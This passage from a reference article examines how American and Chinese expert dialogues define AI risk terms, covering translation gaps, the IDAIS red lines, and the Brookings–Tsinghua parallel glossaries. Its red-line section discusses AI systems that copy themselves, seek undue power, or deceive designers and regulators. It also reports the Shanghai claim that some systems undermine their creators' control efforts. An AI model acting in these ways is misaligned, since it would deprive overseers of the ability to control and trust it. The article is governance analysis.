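# Shared AI Safety Terminology in US–China Expert Dialogues

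## Unofficial talks and the problem of shared words for AI risk

Since 2019, American and Chinese experts have been meeting outside government to discuss the dangers of artificial intelligence. Part of their work is to agree on what terms such as "loss of control", "catastrophic risk" and "meaningful human control" mean or, where they cannot agree, to explain how each side uses them. This reference follows two of these efforts. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together Chinese and Western scientists, who issue joint statements. The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing run a dialogue in which each side writes its own definitions of the same terms. Shared terminology took on more practical importance in September 2026, when the two governments agreed to set up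 a communication line for AI incidents.

### Who talks, and for whom

Diplomats sort such meetings by who takes part. Track I talks are between governments, while Track II talks include only private experts. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) describes Track 1.5 talks, which mix the two, as unofficial meetings that some government officials attend.

The private participants are a varied group. IDAIS is mainly a meeting of scientists, though some company figures signed the statement it issued in Beijing. Yale Law School holds a separate dialogue with a law centre at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) even counts Henry Kissinger's 2023 conversation with President Xi Jinping as Track II diplomacy. In *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial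 Intelligence Governance*, Camp and Bachman (2025) would like more scientists and engineers to take part, because they expect them to spot technical problems and solutions that others miss. Camp and Bachman, who wrote the paper for Sandia, a US national laboratory, also want the national laboratories to play a key role.

Participants in unofficial talks cannot bind a government. A professor who signs a statement commits only herself, though her university's name may give the statement some weight. Any effect on policy is indirect. Guest and Williams think Track II talks could help lead to international institutions, and Siddiqui and colleagues think the talks have already given some evidence that the two governments could agree on which dangers to test for. Official talks can commit states, but those on AI had produced few commitments when Camp and Bachman reviewed them in April 2025. The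 governments recognised the need for formal talks in November 2023 and met in Geneva six months later. Camp and Bachman call the results modest. The most significant was an agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi in November 2024 to avoid giving AI control of nuclear weapons systems.

Private experts also have to be careful about what they say. Guest and Williams, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, worried about two kinds of leak. "Proliferation" is their term for the spread of know-how for building systems with offensive or dual-use abilities, such as writing code for cyberattacks. "Unintended capabilities disclosure" means that a rival learns, against a government's wishes, how capable that country's systems are. This can happen without anyone giving away a secret. If one delegation keeps returning to AI-designed bioweapons, the other may conclude,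 rightly or wrongly, that its counterparts have seen something new in their laboratories.

Guest and Williams advise choosing subjects that need only public information. These include lessons from each country's regulation, good practice at AI companies, how a catastrophic accident might happen, and "red lines", behaviours or capabilities an AI system should never show. Technical safety methods are more awkward to discuss, because a method that makes a model easier to steer often also makes it more useful. Guest and Williams identify a few methods with little of this side effect, including research on how AI systems behave towards one another and on detecting when a system acts abnormally.

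Defining terms seems to fit the low-risk group well, because nobody needs classified knowledge to explain what they mean by "loss of control". Keeping the discussion low-risk is harder once somebody asks for an example. Guest and Williams concede that talks about red lines might be more productive if participants could cite experiments with unreleased models, but participants would have to keep those results to themselves.

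### How a term fails between English and Chinese

The Chinese word 安全 (ānquán) means both "safety" and "security", which English-speaking engineers distinguish. *此安全非彼安全* (roughly, "this anquan is not that anquan"), a paper from Wuhan University (Zhao, 2026), uses a borrowed distinction in which safety concerns harm that a system does to its surroundings, and security concerns harm that the surroundings do to the system. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 to stress national security and criminal misuse. When both words are translated as 安全, the old and new names are the same in Chinese.

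Translators have to choose between "safety" and "security" from context, and they choose differently. The official English title of a 2025 Chinese national standard for generative AI services uses "security". The translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), mostly uses "safety" because, according to a translation note, the standard mainly discusses accidents and unforeseen problems rather than deliberate abuse or sabotage. *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, the ChinAI newsletter's translation of a Chinese think tank report, uses both words in its title. The ambiguity matters to anyone studying catastrophic risk because, as the Carnegie Endowment (2024) warned, it often blurs the line between different types of extreme risk in Chinese discussions.

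Zhao illustrates how the confusion could do damage with a hypothetical self-driving car whose makers argue that they have dealt with every hazardous scenario they identified. An attacker who gets past the signature check on software updates could change how the car perceives the road, which would invalidate that argument. If the review papers use 安全 for every problem, reviewers may repeat the hazard analysis and never ask for an analysis of possible attackers. Zhao proposes keeping 安全 for safety and using 安保 (ānbǎo), a word familiar from the guarding of people and premises, for security, while leaving the official names of laws and standards unchanged. Zhao admits that the strongest objection is settled usage.

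In other cases, one language has no settled word. "AI assurance" is the work of testing and auditing an AI system and arguing, with evidence, that it deserves trust. Zhao knows of no generally accepted Chinese equivalent in China's 2022 national standard for AI terms, and uses AI保障 (AI bǎozhàng) for the time being. Some Chinese terms also lack a settled English equivalent. The *Lexicon* (2022) from DigiChina, a Stanford University project, has an article on 自主创新 (zìzhǔ chuàngxīn), a central phrase of Chinese technology policy. Translators usually write "indigenous innovation" and sometimes "independent innovation", which suggest slightly different policies to an English reader. Many AI terms cause no such trouble. In the *CSET-ETO Chinese Technical Glossary*, Ben Murphy translates AI对齐 as "AI alignment" without a note or an alternative.

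A correctly translated term can also mislead if each side attaches a different doctrine to it. "Safety" in the generative AI standard is an example, even if it is the right English word. CSET's *Translation Snapshot* (2025) describes an earlier draft of that standard as primarily concerned with stopping AI systems from producing content that the Communist Party finds objectionable, from pornography, hate speech and defamation to criticism of the Party's monopoly on power. Some of the risks in the related technical document, such as algorithmic bias and leaks of personal data, would be familiar anywhere. But an American engineer who hears "AI safety requirements" is unlikely to think of rules on how a chatbot should answer questions about Chinese history.

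The same difference appears when both countries face the same danger. Siddiqui and colleagues found that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-linked think tank, tested AI models for hazardous-chemicals content under the heading of "content security", alongside gambling and pornography. CAICT was checking whether a model produces forbidden material. On chemical and biological weapons, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI focused on how much a model adds to what a would-be attacker could already find on the internet, so a model could fail one test and pass the other. CAICT later renamed its category "bottom lines/red lines", which is closer to Western usage, but the new name does not by itself change the test. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) goes further and argues that Chinese and Western ideas of safe AI differ fundamentally.

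### Translation lists, parallel glossaries and joint statements

Experts have produced three kinds of document that bear on these problems, and all three can look from a distance like an agreed dictionary.

Murphy's glossary pairs more than 15,000 Chinese terms with English translations and adds notes where he thinks readers need them. According to *Documentation*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which hosts the glossary, Murphy is its sole creator and final arbiter, many entries are tentative, and some are wrong. He can depart from official translations. For example, the Chinese authorities call one Party body the "Central Publicity Department" in English, but Murphy writes "Central Propaganda Department" because he considers the official name misleading. A list like this records the translator's judgement about usage and doesn't commit anyone in either country to a policy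 or a definition.

Brookings and CISS chose to produce parallel glossaries, in which each side writes its own definitions of the same terms. Each side is responsible only for its own entries and does not endorse the other's, so neither has to concede anything to finish. The two definitions of a term may contradict each other, which is still useful to know, provided readers do not mistake the glossaries for an agreement.

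When people from both sides sign a joint statement, they commit themselves to the same sentences, which is more than either kind of glossary achieves. But if a key word is left undefined, they may have agreed to less than it seems. The IDAIS statement from Beijing set red lines against, among other things, AI systems that copy themselves autonomously and systems that deceive regulators. In May 2024, Guest and Williams were still proposing that experts use unofficial talks to work out in detail what complying with existing red lines means.

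For example, a translation list would give only "loss of control" for the Chinese term 失控 (shīkòng). Parallel glossaries would give each side's account of when control is lost. Both delegations could sign a joint statement that loss of control must never happen, even if they had different events in mind.

### Where the two countries' documents overlap

Shared words are of limited use if the two countries worry about different things. Siddiqui and colleagues tried to establish how closely the two countries' stated concerns match. Siddiqui works at the Safe AI Forum, the organisation behind IDAIS, so he has an interest in dialogue going well. In April 2024, the team collected 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, most of them from 2023 or later. These included laws and regulations, technical standards, two Chinese scholars' drafts of an AI law, company white papers and the papers that companies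 publish with new models. The team left out international declarations because they wanted to see what each country tells its own public.

Researchers fluent in both languages read the originals line by line and extracted 430 passages. They labelled each passage by the risk or governance approach it addressed, using an adapted version of a CSET classification scheme. Two authors then independently graded the overlap on each topic and discussed their disagreements. "Strong" meant that most or all of the material showed the same understanding on both sides, "moderate" meant partial agreement with important differences, and "weak" meant that most of the evidence pointed to different understandings or emphases. The team did not calculate how often its coders agreed, so the grades are expert judgements, and a different team might have graded some topics differently.

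| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Limited transparency for users; poor reliability | Using AI to improve safety; convening companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Lack of robustness; bias and discrimination; systems that people cannot interpret or explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | External audits; licensing and registration; watermarking; model evaluations; adversarial testing |
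| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; information disclosure; controls on inputs such as data and computing power; liability; pilots and testbeds |

The two risks with strong overlap are problems that a buyer of any software might complain about. Siddiqui and colleagues therefore suggest discussing technical standards for reliability and robustness, but only for commercial products and not for national security. They would have the official talks cover testing for dangerous capabilities and keeping advanced AI from non-state groups.

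The comparison is less even than the headline figures suggest. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from the executive branch, many of them from Biden's executive order, which President Trump has since revoked. Of the 241 Chinese passages, 115 came from companies. The grades therefore compare, to a fair extent, the 2023 White House with Chinese technology firms. The paper acknowledges its heavy reliance on the order. It also notes that the second Trump administration has avoided the word "safety" altogether, which shows that the English vocabulary can change quickly too.

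Agreement on "dangerous capabilities" gets a single grade of moderate, but it varies widely by capability. The authors found quite strong overlap on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, although a Chinese standards committee included AI-made chemical and biological weapons in one version of a safety standard in 2024 and removed them from a later draft. American developers were worried about AI that persuades people at scale, but Chinese sources contained little on the subject. On AI systems that act autonomously, copy themselves or evade human oversight, the authors found some concern in China and much wider discussion in the United States. So in mid-2024 the two countries' domestic documents overlapped least on some of the dangers for which the scientists at IDAIS had already signed common red lines.

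## The scientists' red lines, 2023 to 2025

The scientists at IDAIS agreed on red lines before they had worked out how to recognise when one had been crossed. They proposed the idea in October 2023 and named five lines in March 2024. At later meetings they repeatedly discussed who should check for crossings and how.

### Five meetings, from Ditchley Park to London

Published accounts differ on where and when the first meeting took place. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, a magazine version of a later IDAIS statement, places it at Bletchley Park, where the British government held its AI Safety Summit in November 2023. The organisers' record, IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, places it at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR) also names Ditchley Park and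 dates the meeting to 18–20 October. IDAIS gives the date as 31 October, which is probably when it released the meeting's statement.

Four people convened the meeting: Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao; Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley; and Ya-Qin Zhang, founding dean of Tsinghua AIR. More than 20 scientists and governance experts attended, but only some of them signed. IDAIS lists 19 signatories.

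The signatories recommended "defining clear red lines", but their statement did not list any. They also recommended shutting down any AI system that crossed a red line, along with all its copies. They wanted governments to register models above a certain level of capability, and leading developers to spend at least a third of their research budget on safety. In *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, an announcement from his Berkeley research centre, CHAI, Russell said that developers who cannot demonstrate safety "cannot build or deploy their systems. Full stop." IDAIS records no presentation to officials or companies at Ditchley, but the organisers hoped to inform talks between governments, and the Bletchley summit was days away.

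The list came five months later, in Beijing, on 10 and 11 March 2024. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #13* counts 24 signatories. Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, signed for the first time, as did Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister. ByteDance's head of research and the chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI also signed, but nobody from a large American AI developer did.

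On the second day, the group presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including 01.AI founder Kai-Fu Lee. Officials "expressed enthusiasm about the consensus statement", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, a release from FAR.AI, the non-profit that then ran the Safe AI Forum. This is the organisers' own impression and gives little indication of which restrictions the officials would accept. The organisers mention no comparable session with American officials.

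In Venice, from 5 to 8 September 2024, the scientists turned to enforcement (*Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, 2024). In their statement, they proposed agreements between states on preparing for AI emergencies, including incident reporting and contingency plans. They also proposed a "safety assurance framework" that would require developers to show their national authorities that a system will not cross lines such as the Beijing ones. The 31 names on IDAIS's list include Sam Bowman of Anthropic, the first signatory from a leading American developer, and a senior manager at the Infocomm Media Development Authority, a Singapore government body. Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland, also signed. She and a group of policymakers joined on the second day, when the scientists presented the statement.

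The Shanghai meeting of 22–25 July 2025 dealt mainly with deception. The signatories declared that some current systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". They called for "Global Verifiable Red Lines", meaning actions that AI must never take, and for an international body to coordinate standards and verification. Bowman signed again, as did a co-founder of the Chinese developer StepFun and two people from CAICT, the state-linked think tank. Afterwards the scientists met senior Chinese officials and executives of Chinese technology companies.

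In *“AI教父”辛顿, 姚期智等科学家:确保高级人工智能系统的对齐与人类控制,保障人类福祉*, an article for the Chinese news site Huanqiu, 古 (2025) compared the Beijing statement to the spell that tightens the Monkey King's headband in *Journey to the West*. 古 described the Beijing statement as a way to prevent misuse, and the Shanghai statement as a way to keep general-purpose AI aligned and under control. This contrast is too simple, because only one of the five Beijing lines, the one on weapons, is plainly about misuse.

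Misuse became the main subject at the fifth meeting, held at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) lists the four original convenors among the signatories. The full text appears in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). The signatories warned that people with very limited means would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, and that biological misuse was not far behind. They said the United States and China had a particular responsibility for coordination. The declaration mentions loss of control only near the end, as a further risk, and does not use the phrase "red line". Neither Tsinghua account mentions a session with officials or companies.

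### What each Beijing line forbids

The five red lines in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) take up about a hundred words. Three of them concern things that no system should "be able to" do. This wording has the advantage that evaluators can test for an ability before a model's release, but a system would cross the line by having the ability, even if it never used it. Together with the Oxford statement, this wording would mean shutting down a model and every copy of it for something it had done only in a laboratory.

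**Autonomous replication or improvement.** No system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". Copying is the easiest thing on the list to check. Evaluators can put a model on an isolated network and see whether it can copy its own files to a second machine and run there. Outside evaluators would need the developer's cooperation, but the result would be fairly clear.

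Improvement is much harder to judge, partly because the red line also covers creating new systems "of similar or greater abilities". Suppose a company gives its AI agents standing permission to write and run training code, and an engineer reviews the results once a week. One reviewer might accept the permission as explicit approval, while another might want a human decision on every change. "Assistance" is no clearer, since people always supply the chips and electricity, so any improvement could count as assisted.

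**Power seeking.** No system should "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence". This red line covers what a system does, not what it is able to do. It is the least testable of the five because almost everything depends on the word "unduly". Any useful agent acquires some power in its work, for example when it asks for a password or books time on a server. If an agent facing a deadline rents extra computers on its owner's account, an auditor can establish from the logs what it rented and what it spent. Whether that was undue depends on what the owner had allowed, and on a standard that the signatories did not supply.

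**Assisting weapon development.** No system should "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction". Researchers can measure such an increase by giving two groups the same task and only one group the AI system. The London signatories cite controlled studies in which AI substantially helped with writing virology protocols, compared with internet access alone.

So an outsider could measure the effect, but would first have to choose the "actors" and decide how large an increase is substantial. A model might help a chemistry student a great deal but a state weapons laboratory not at all. "Design" may also leave out help with buying ingredients or spreading a finished agent. The same line forbids systems to "violate the biological or chemical weapons convention", but those treaties bind states, and it is unclear what would count as a violation by software. Even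 if a test were well designed, most outsiders would probably see only a summary, because the detailed results could help an attacker.

**Cyberattacks.** Under this red line, no system should be able to carry out cyberattacks "autonomously" if they would cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm". Testers can see whether a model breaks into a simulated network without help, but they have to estimate the losses. After a real attack, investigators can add up the damage, but they need the operator's records to find out how much a person steered the system. It is unclear whether an attack is autonomous if a person chooses the target and leaves the rest to the system.

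There is no set amount at which a loss counts as "serious". A loss of $500,000 might close a small clinic but go almost unnoticed at a large bank. To apply "equivalent harm", someone would have to decide how large a financial loss is equivalent to a hospital losing its computers for a day.

**Deception.** No system should be able to "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" how likely or able it is to cross the other four lines. This line therefore has all the gaps of the other four, and it also doesn't define how often a system must mislead people to do so "consistently". Testers can check whether a model behaves differently when it has evidence that nobody is watching. But a model that deceives well enough would pass, so a clean result is weaker evidence here than it would be for copying. The wording also covers innocent cases, such as a system that has hidden nothing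 but that regulators misunderstand because they ask the wrong questions.

In Shanghai, the scientists claimed that some AI systems can and do undermine safety efforts, which comes close to describing a breach of this last red line. IDAIS did not declare a breach in its summary of the meeting. It is hard to see how the signatories could have determined whether one had occurred without a rate for "consistently" or an agreed way to measure misunderstanding.

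### Two languages, two strengths

IDAIS publishes its statements in English and Chinese, and one version is sometimes worded more strongly than the other. Tsinghua AIR says the English version is the original for the Oxford and London statements. The table compares passages from these two statements in both languages, including both Oxford sentences on red lines.

| Passage | English | Chinese, translated literally | Difference |
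|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, proof of safety | Developers "should demonstrate to regulators' satisfaction" that systems will not cross the lines | Developers must (必须) prove this to regulators in order to obtain their approval (批准) | The Chinese is stronger and makes approval an explicit aim |
| Oxford, shutdown | Crossing a line would "mandate immediate termination" | The system and all its copies must (须) shut down immediately | None in force |
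| Oxford, existential risk | AI "may pose an existential risk" | AI will (将) pose an existential risk | A possibility becomes a prediction |
| London, what is at stake | "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" | Hundreds of billions of dollars (数千亿美元) and tens of millions of lives (数千万条生命) | Less money, more lives |
| London, non-state actors | Non-governmental entities "with intent and capacity to misuse AI capabilities" | Actors without government authorisation (未经政府授权的行为者) | Different groups qualify |

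The first difference affects what a red line would mean in practice, because the Chinese sentence describes something close to a licensing system, while the English doesn't specify what happens once the regulator is satisfied. The two also differ on who has to provide the proof. In Chinese, the duty applies to the most advanced models, during training and before deployment. The English can also mean that every developer must provide proof before deployment, and that only those with the most advanced models must also do so during training. An American and a Chinese signatory could therefore disagree about who needs permission to release a model.

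The London definition could cause trouble during an incident. The English definition covers a private hacking group that works for an intelligence agency, because the group is non-governmental and has the intent and capacity to misuse AI. The Chinese definition excludes the same group because it has a government's authorisation. Two officials could read the same warning about non-state actors and disagree about whether it applied to an attack by such a group.

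These differences look more like translation choices or slips than negotiated positions. Chinese groups large numbers in units of ten thousand, so translators can easily add or drop a zero. But a reader who has only one version cannot know that.

Some translations also became more exact. The 2023 English text calls AI safety a "global public good", an economic term for something that benefits everyone and that nobody can be excluded from. The Chinese version used 全球的共同利益, which is closer to "the common interest of the world". By the Venice meeting, Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024) was using 全球公共产品, the standard economic term.

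The same Chinese account warns of 滥用或失控, "misuse or loss of control". The English phrase, which Futurism quotes in its headline, is "loss of human control or malicious use". A person can misuse a system without malice, so the Chinese wording is a little broader.

### General lines or measurable ones

After the Beijing meeting, scientists from China and the West had signed the same five prohibitions, as had some people who build the AI systems covered. Anyone can compare a signatory's later conduct with the text. Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher who signed, told Silicon UK that there had been "remarkable agreement" about the lines humanity must never cross.

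The signatories' agreement fell short of a rule. The Oxford statement included automatic shutdown as a penalty but specified no red lines. The Beijing statement, which did specify them, no longer mentioned automatic shutdown. It did not define its qualifiers or set thresholds, and nobody had the job of ruling on a particular system. The signatories did propose an international audit, but it would only decide whether a country's regulations met global standards. They also called for multilateral institutions with enforcement powers, which did not yet exist.

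The organisers' case for starting with short, general lines is partly about timing. In Beijing they described the lines as a way for countries to coordinate, called the list "non-exhaustive" and promised to add to it. Methods for testing the lines were to follow "prior to there being a meaningful risk of them being crossed". Brian Tse, the chief executive of Concordia AI, made a related argument at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. In his speech, which Concordia AI published, he said countries should take precautions and urgently seek agreement on which risks are intolerable, because nobody knows how quickly AI will develop and the stakes are high.

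Diplomacy is another argument for general wording. If the Beijing group had tried to agree on a dollar figure for "serious" losses, it might have left without a statement. Precise thresholds would have required the group to discuss in detail what each country's models can do, and Guest and Williams warned participants about disclosing that kind of information. Developers can also design systems to stay just below a published number.

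Critics answer that a regulator can do little to enforce a line nobody can measure. Futurism found the Venice statement "relatively vague" about what the risks are and how they might come about. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025) states that red lines must meet certain conditions to be effective and enforceable, and it distinguishes limits on harmful uses by people from limits on harmful behaviour by AI systems. The Beijing list includes both kinds. A company might enforce the weapons line by checking who its customers are and what they ask for, but those checks would do little about a model that copies itself.

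Much of the disagreement turns on who has to prove what. The Beijing signatories placed the onus on developers, who would have to show through tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs that their systems will not cross the lines. Russell takes the same view. He told reporters in 2025, according to The Verge Today, that companies can comply "by not building AGI until they know how to make it safe", as nuclear engineers had to learn how to stop reactors from exploding before they built power plants. ("AGI" is artificial general intelligence, a system at least as capable as humans across most tasks.)

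If the burden of proof falls on the developer, a regulator may not need a precise line in advance and can reject a weak case. But the developer still has to know what to prove. A company told to show that its model will never "unduly" gain influence could fail under a strict regulator and pass under a lenient one with the same evidence. This is a serious weakness in an agreement between two countries, because each could approve its own companies' models and accuse the other of breaking the agreement. General lines are good enough for starting a negotiation, but the critics have the better argument when it comes to judging compliance.

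Later work moved some way towards them. One session in Venice covered early-warning thresholds, which would let developers and regulators act before a model reaches a red line. The Shanghai signatories called for "verifiable" red lines and described them in terms of actions instead of abilities. Inspectors can look for evidence of an action, though in some cases only after the damage is done.

In September 2025, a much larger group launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines during the United Nations General Assembly. RTHK's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' in open letter* (2025) reported more than 200 prominent signatories, including ten Nobel laureates as well as scientists at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The organisers later counted more than 300, along with over 90 organisations.

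The call added political weight more than technical detail. Its list of dangers, from engineered pandemics to mass unemployment, is broader than the range the Beijing lines cover. It also warns that "meaningful human control" will become harder to exert. In arms control, that phrase usually refers to human judgement over the use of a weapon, but here it covers advanced AI in general.

The meaning of "red line" also shifted. In Beijing the lines mostly concerned what a system is able to do, and in Shanghai what it must never do. RTHK, citing the call's creators, describes red lines as internationally agreed bans on *uses* that are too risky under any circumstances. A negotiator who proposes "red lines for AI" could mean any of these, and each would need a different kind of inspection.

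Niki Iliadis of The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, told reporters at the launch that companies' own safety policies "fall short for real enforcement". She wanted an independent global institution "with teeth" to define, monitor and enforce the lines. Such an institution would provide the missing means of judging violations, but it would also be left to write the definitions.

The Future Society took up the definitions at a meeting in December 2025. Its *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) has separate sections on loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, all of which overlap with the Beijing list. Other sections cover the manipulation of people, AI control of critical infrastructure, autonomous weapons and human rights. Working area by area makes sense because a test for help with pathogens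 has little in common with a test for manipulation, but each new area also adds terms to define.

Zeng, one of the Beijing signatories, has taken a different approach. The slides *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI* describe a move from passively preventing risk to actively improving the "symbiosis" of humans and AI. That may be a worthwhile aim, but it would be even harder to check than the red lines.

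The London statement of 2026 comes closest to what the critics wanted. Its signatories asked governments and developers to agree, in a "legal compact", on levels of cyber capability that would trigger testing before release and, where necessary, a delay. For biology, they proposed graded oversight modelled on the safety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. They also wanted the leading AI countries to build their own capacity to run the tests, so that the judgement would not rest with developers alone.

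An outsider could check whether a model had reached such a threshold once it was set, but the signatories gave no numbers and left governments and companies to choose them. Their proposal was also weaker than a red line, because a developer could still sell a model that reached the threshold after delaying it, assessing the risk and fixing the problem.

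## Two parallel glossaries: the Brookings–Tsinghua terms of August 2024

The IDAIS scientists signed common texts but left most of the key words undefined. The Brookings and CISS experts instead spent years asking each other what they meant by particular words, and on 30 August 2024 they published two separate lists of definitions with almost identical headings. Both lists are mainly about weapons and the people who command them.

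### How the dialogue began, and who paid for it

Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, traces the dialogue to a forum Tsinghua hosted in July 2019, which included a special session on AI. In the Brookings webinar *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025), she recalled that Brookings then approached Fu Ying, who chaired CISS and would later sign the IDAIS red lines, about a US–China dialogue on AI and national security. The two teams first met in Beijing on 23 October 2019 and had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026).

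Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue at Brookings, said at the same webinar that talk of an AI arms race was then common in both capitals, while the two governments hardly communicated on the subject. He feared that each country would build up its forces because it misunderstood the other's actions. He also thought that norms against the spread of nuclear weapons had begun between two rivals and later reached other countries, and he hoped norms for AI might spread the same way.

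The money came from the Berggruen Institute and from the Minderoo Foundation, an Australian charity founded by Andrew Forrest. Forrest told the webinar that the agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi on human control of nuclear weapons resulted from the publication of a "common glossary". But Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, a commentary from April 2024, listed human control over nuclear launch decisions among the experts' shared understandings months before either glossary appeared. None of the August entries deals with such decisions. The definitions therefore probably did not contribute to the presidents' agreement, though the talks may have.

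For more than a year, the participants kept the meetings and their findings confidential. *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* (Fu and Allen, 2020) gave the first detailed account. John Allen, a retired Marine Corps general, was then president of Brookings. The early rounds covered off-limits targets and training data, human oversight, and international norms. The Chinese team proposed grading weapons on five levels, from "semi-automated" to "fully automated", but the Chinese glossary does not include this scale.

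Before the first rounds, each team also wrote memos for the other, including some on how AI systems fail. Meserole considered these among the most useful papers of the dialogue. He argued that if American planners believe their Chinese counterparts do not understand the dangers, they have a reason to cut corners themselves, and vice versa. The teams later used the same procedure for the glossaries, with each side writing down its own view before the two compared them.

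The teams devoted a session to definitions in October 2021, according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Co-Hosts US-China Artificial Intelligence Dialogue on Security Round V*. In April 2022, they compared definitions of lethal autonomous weapons (Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Hosts Round VI of US-China AI Dialogue on Security* (2022)).

### Who sat on each side

The Brookings–CISS teams had many more members from defence than IDAIS did. Colin Kahl, who led the American delegation when the glossaries appeared, had been the Pentagon's under secretary for policy in the Biden administration. Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Organizes the Tenth Round of U.S.-China Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a record of the last meeting before publication, also names Jackie Kerr of the US National Defense University, who co-chaired the session on terms, and Michael Sellitto of the AI developer Anthropic. Jacquelyn Schneider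 of the Hoover Institution ran a crisis simulation.

Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) lists the 14 members of the Chinese group that wrote the definitions. Two of them, Zhu Qichao and Xie Haibin, are professors at the National University of Defense Technology, part of the Chinese military. Xu Weidi and Zhang Ling are retired senior colonels who had worked at China's National Defense University. The group also included Li Qiang, who directs an institute of military law, and several scholars of international relations.

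These people were well placed to know how officers use a term. Each team had members who worked for military universities, so the dialogue only loosely fits the idea of Track II as talks among private experts. The Chinese team's membership was not fully public. Tsinghua CISS's *China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Interim Report* (2024) names 17 people and then mentions "a few important team members who prefer not to be identified". Brookings credits its definitions to "the U.S. experts" in the dialogue without naming them.

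### Why the teams wrote two lists

The two institutions described their goal differently. In the interim report, CISS spoke of compiling a comprehensive manual of terms. Its experts had proposed 64 terms and the Americans 42, and 25 of these had reached what CISS called "joint interpretation". Xiao told the webinar that five nuclear powers' joint glossary of nuclear terms had encouraged her team to hope for something similar. According to the Brookings commentary, written at about the same time, the teams wanted to compare the definitions that each government's agencies had already published, rather than seek "the lowest common denominator of a shared definition".

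The lists published in August follow the Brookings description. It is unclear what "joint interpretation" meant, but no entry has a jointly written text. China Daily called the result a "shared glossary", which is an easy mistake to make because the headings match so closely.

Keeping two lists makes practical sense. An American professor can explain a Pentagon directive but cannot amend it, and a Chinese professor is in the same position with a paper that the Foreign Ministry has submitted to the United Nations. Any compromise between two such texts would have departed from at least one of them, leaving the teams with a definition that they all liked but that at least one government did not use.

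Brookings (2024) states that the glossary's purpose is "a precise understanding of each other's intended meanings" in discussions of AI and national security. It adds that "in no case are definitions offered as official or authoritative", even where the experts copied them from government documents, and that official policy will supersede them. The Chinese document has no such preamble, though its title describes the findings as interim. Both sides intended to add terms later. They added nine on catastrophe and escalation in March 2025 and "loss of control" in January 2026.

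### What the experts built the definitions from

Each list has 26 entries in five groups: three on weapons, ten on autonomous platforms such as drones and robots, six on the underlying technology, four on command and control, and three on the relationship between humans and machines.

The American experts took most of their military definitions from Defense Department documents, including the dictionary of military terms, the directive on autonomous weapons and the manuals for joint operations. They took their definitions of deep learning and neural networks from the 2021 report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the president. They used think tank definitions for a few terms that the government had not defined, and wrote some entries themselves.

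The Chinese experts relied on a 2011 dictionary of military terms issued by the People's Liberation Army, a military encyclopaedia, and China's 2022 national standard for AI terms. For autonomous weapons, they quoted the working paper that China submitted to UN talks in 2022. Some of their sources have much less authority. Part of the entry on swarms comes from a textbook, and the definition of "intelligent weapons" is the group's own compilation of what Chinese scholars had written over 20 years.

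Schneider gave a likely reason for this mixture. She told the webinar that the United States had published and discussed its policies on military AI, while the Americans were still waiting for comparable public documents from China. She was speaking as a member of the American team, but the footnotes partly support her. Chinese readers can learn something about the rules American officers must follow from a definition in a Pentagon directive. American readers can learn how a Chinese engineer might use a word from a textbook definition, but they learn little about the Chinese military.

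The English version also leaves out the Chinese version's notes on sources. These show, for example, that the entry on controllability draws on the Foreign Ministry's 2021 position paper on military AI. Without them, an American reader could easily mistake a definition with some official backing for the group's own opinion.

The headings sometimes fit only one country's definitions. Both lists have an entry for "chain of decision". The American heading names six steps, from target identification to "task reset", but only the Chinese experts define all six, mostly as things that an AI system does or that people do to its decisions. In their account, the AI system itself determines whether a target is friend or foe, and then verifies the result. Under the same heading, the American experts define four terms from ordinary military targeting without mentioning AI, and they never define "task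 termination" or "task reset". Under "intelligent weapons", they define intelligence in unmanned systems instead, and they don't tell the reader about either substitution.

### Four comparisons

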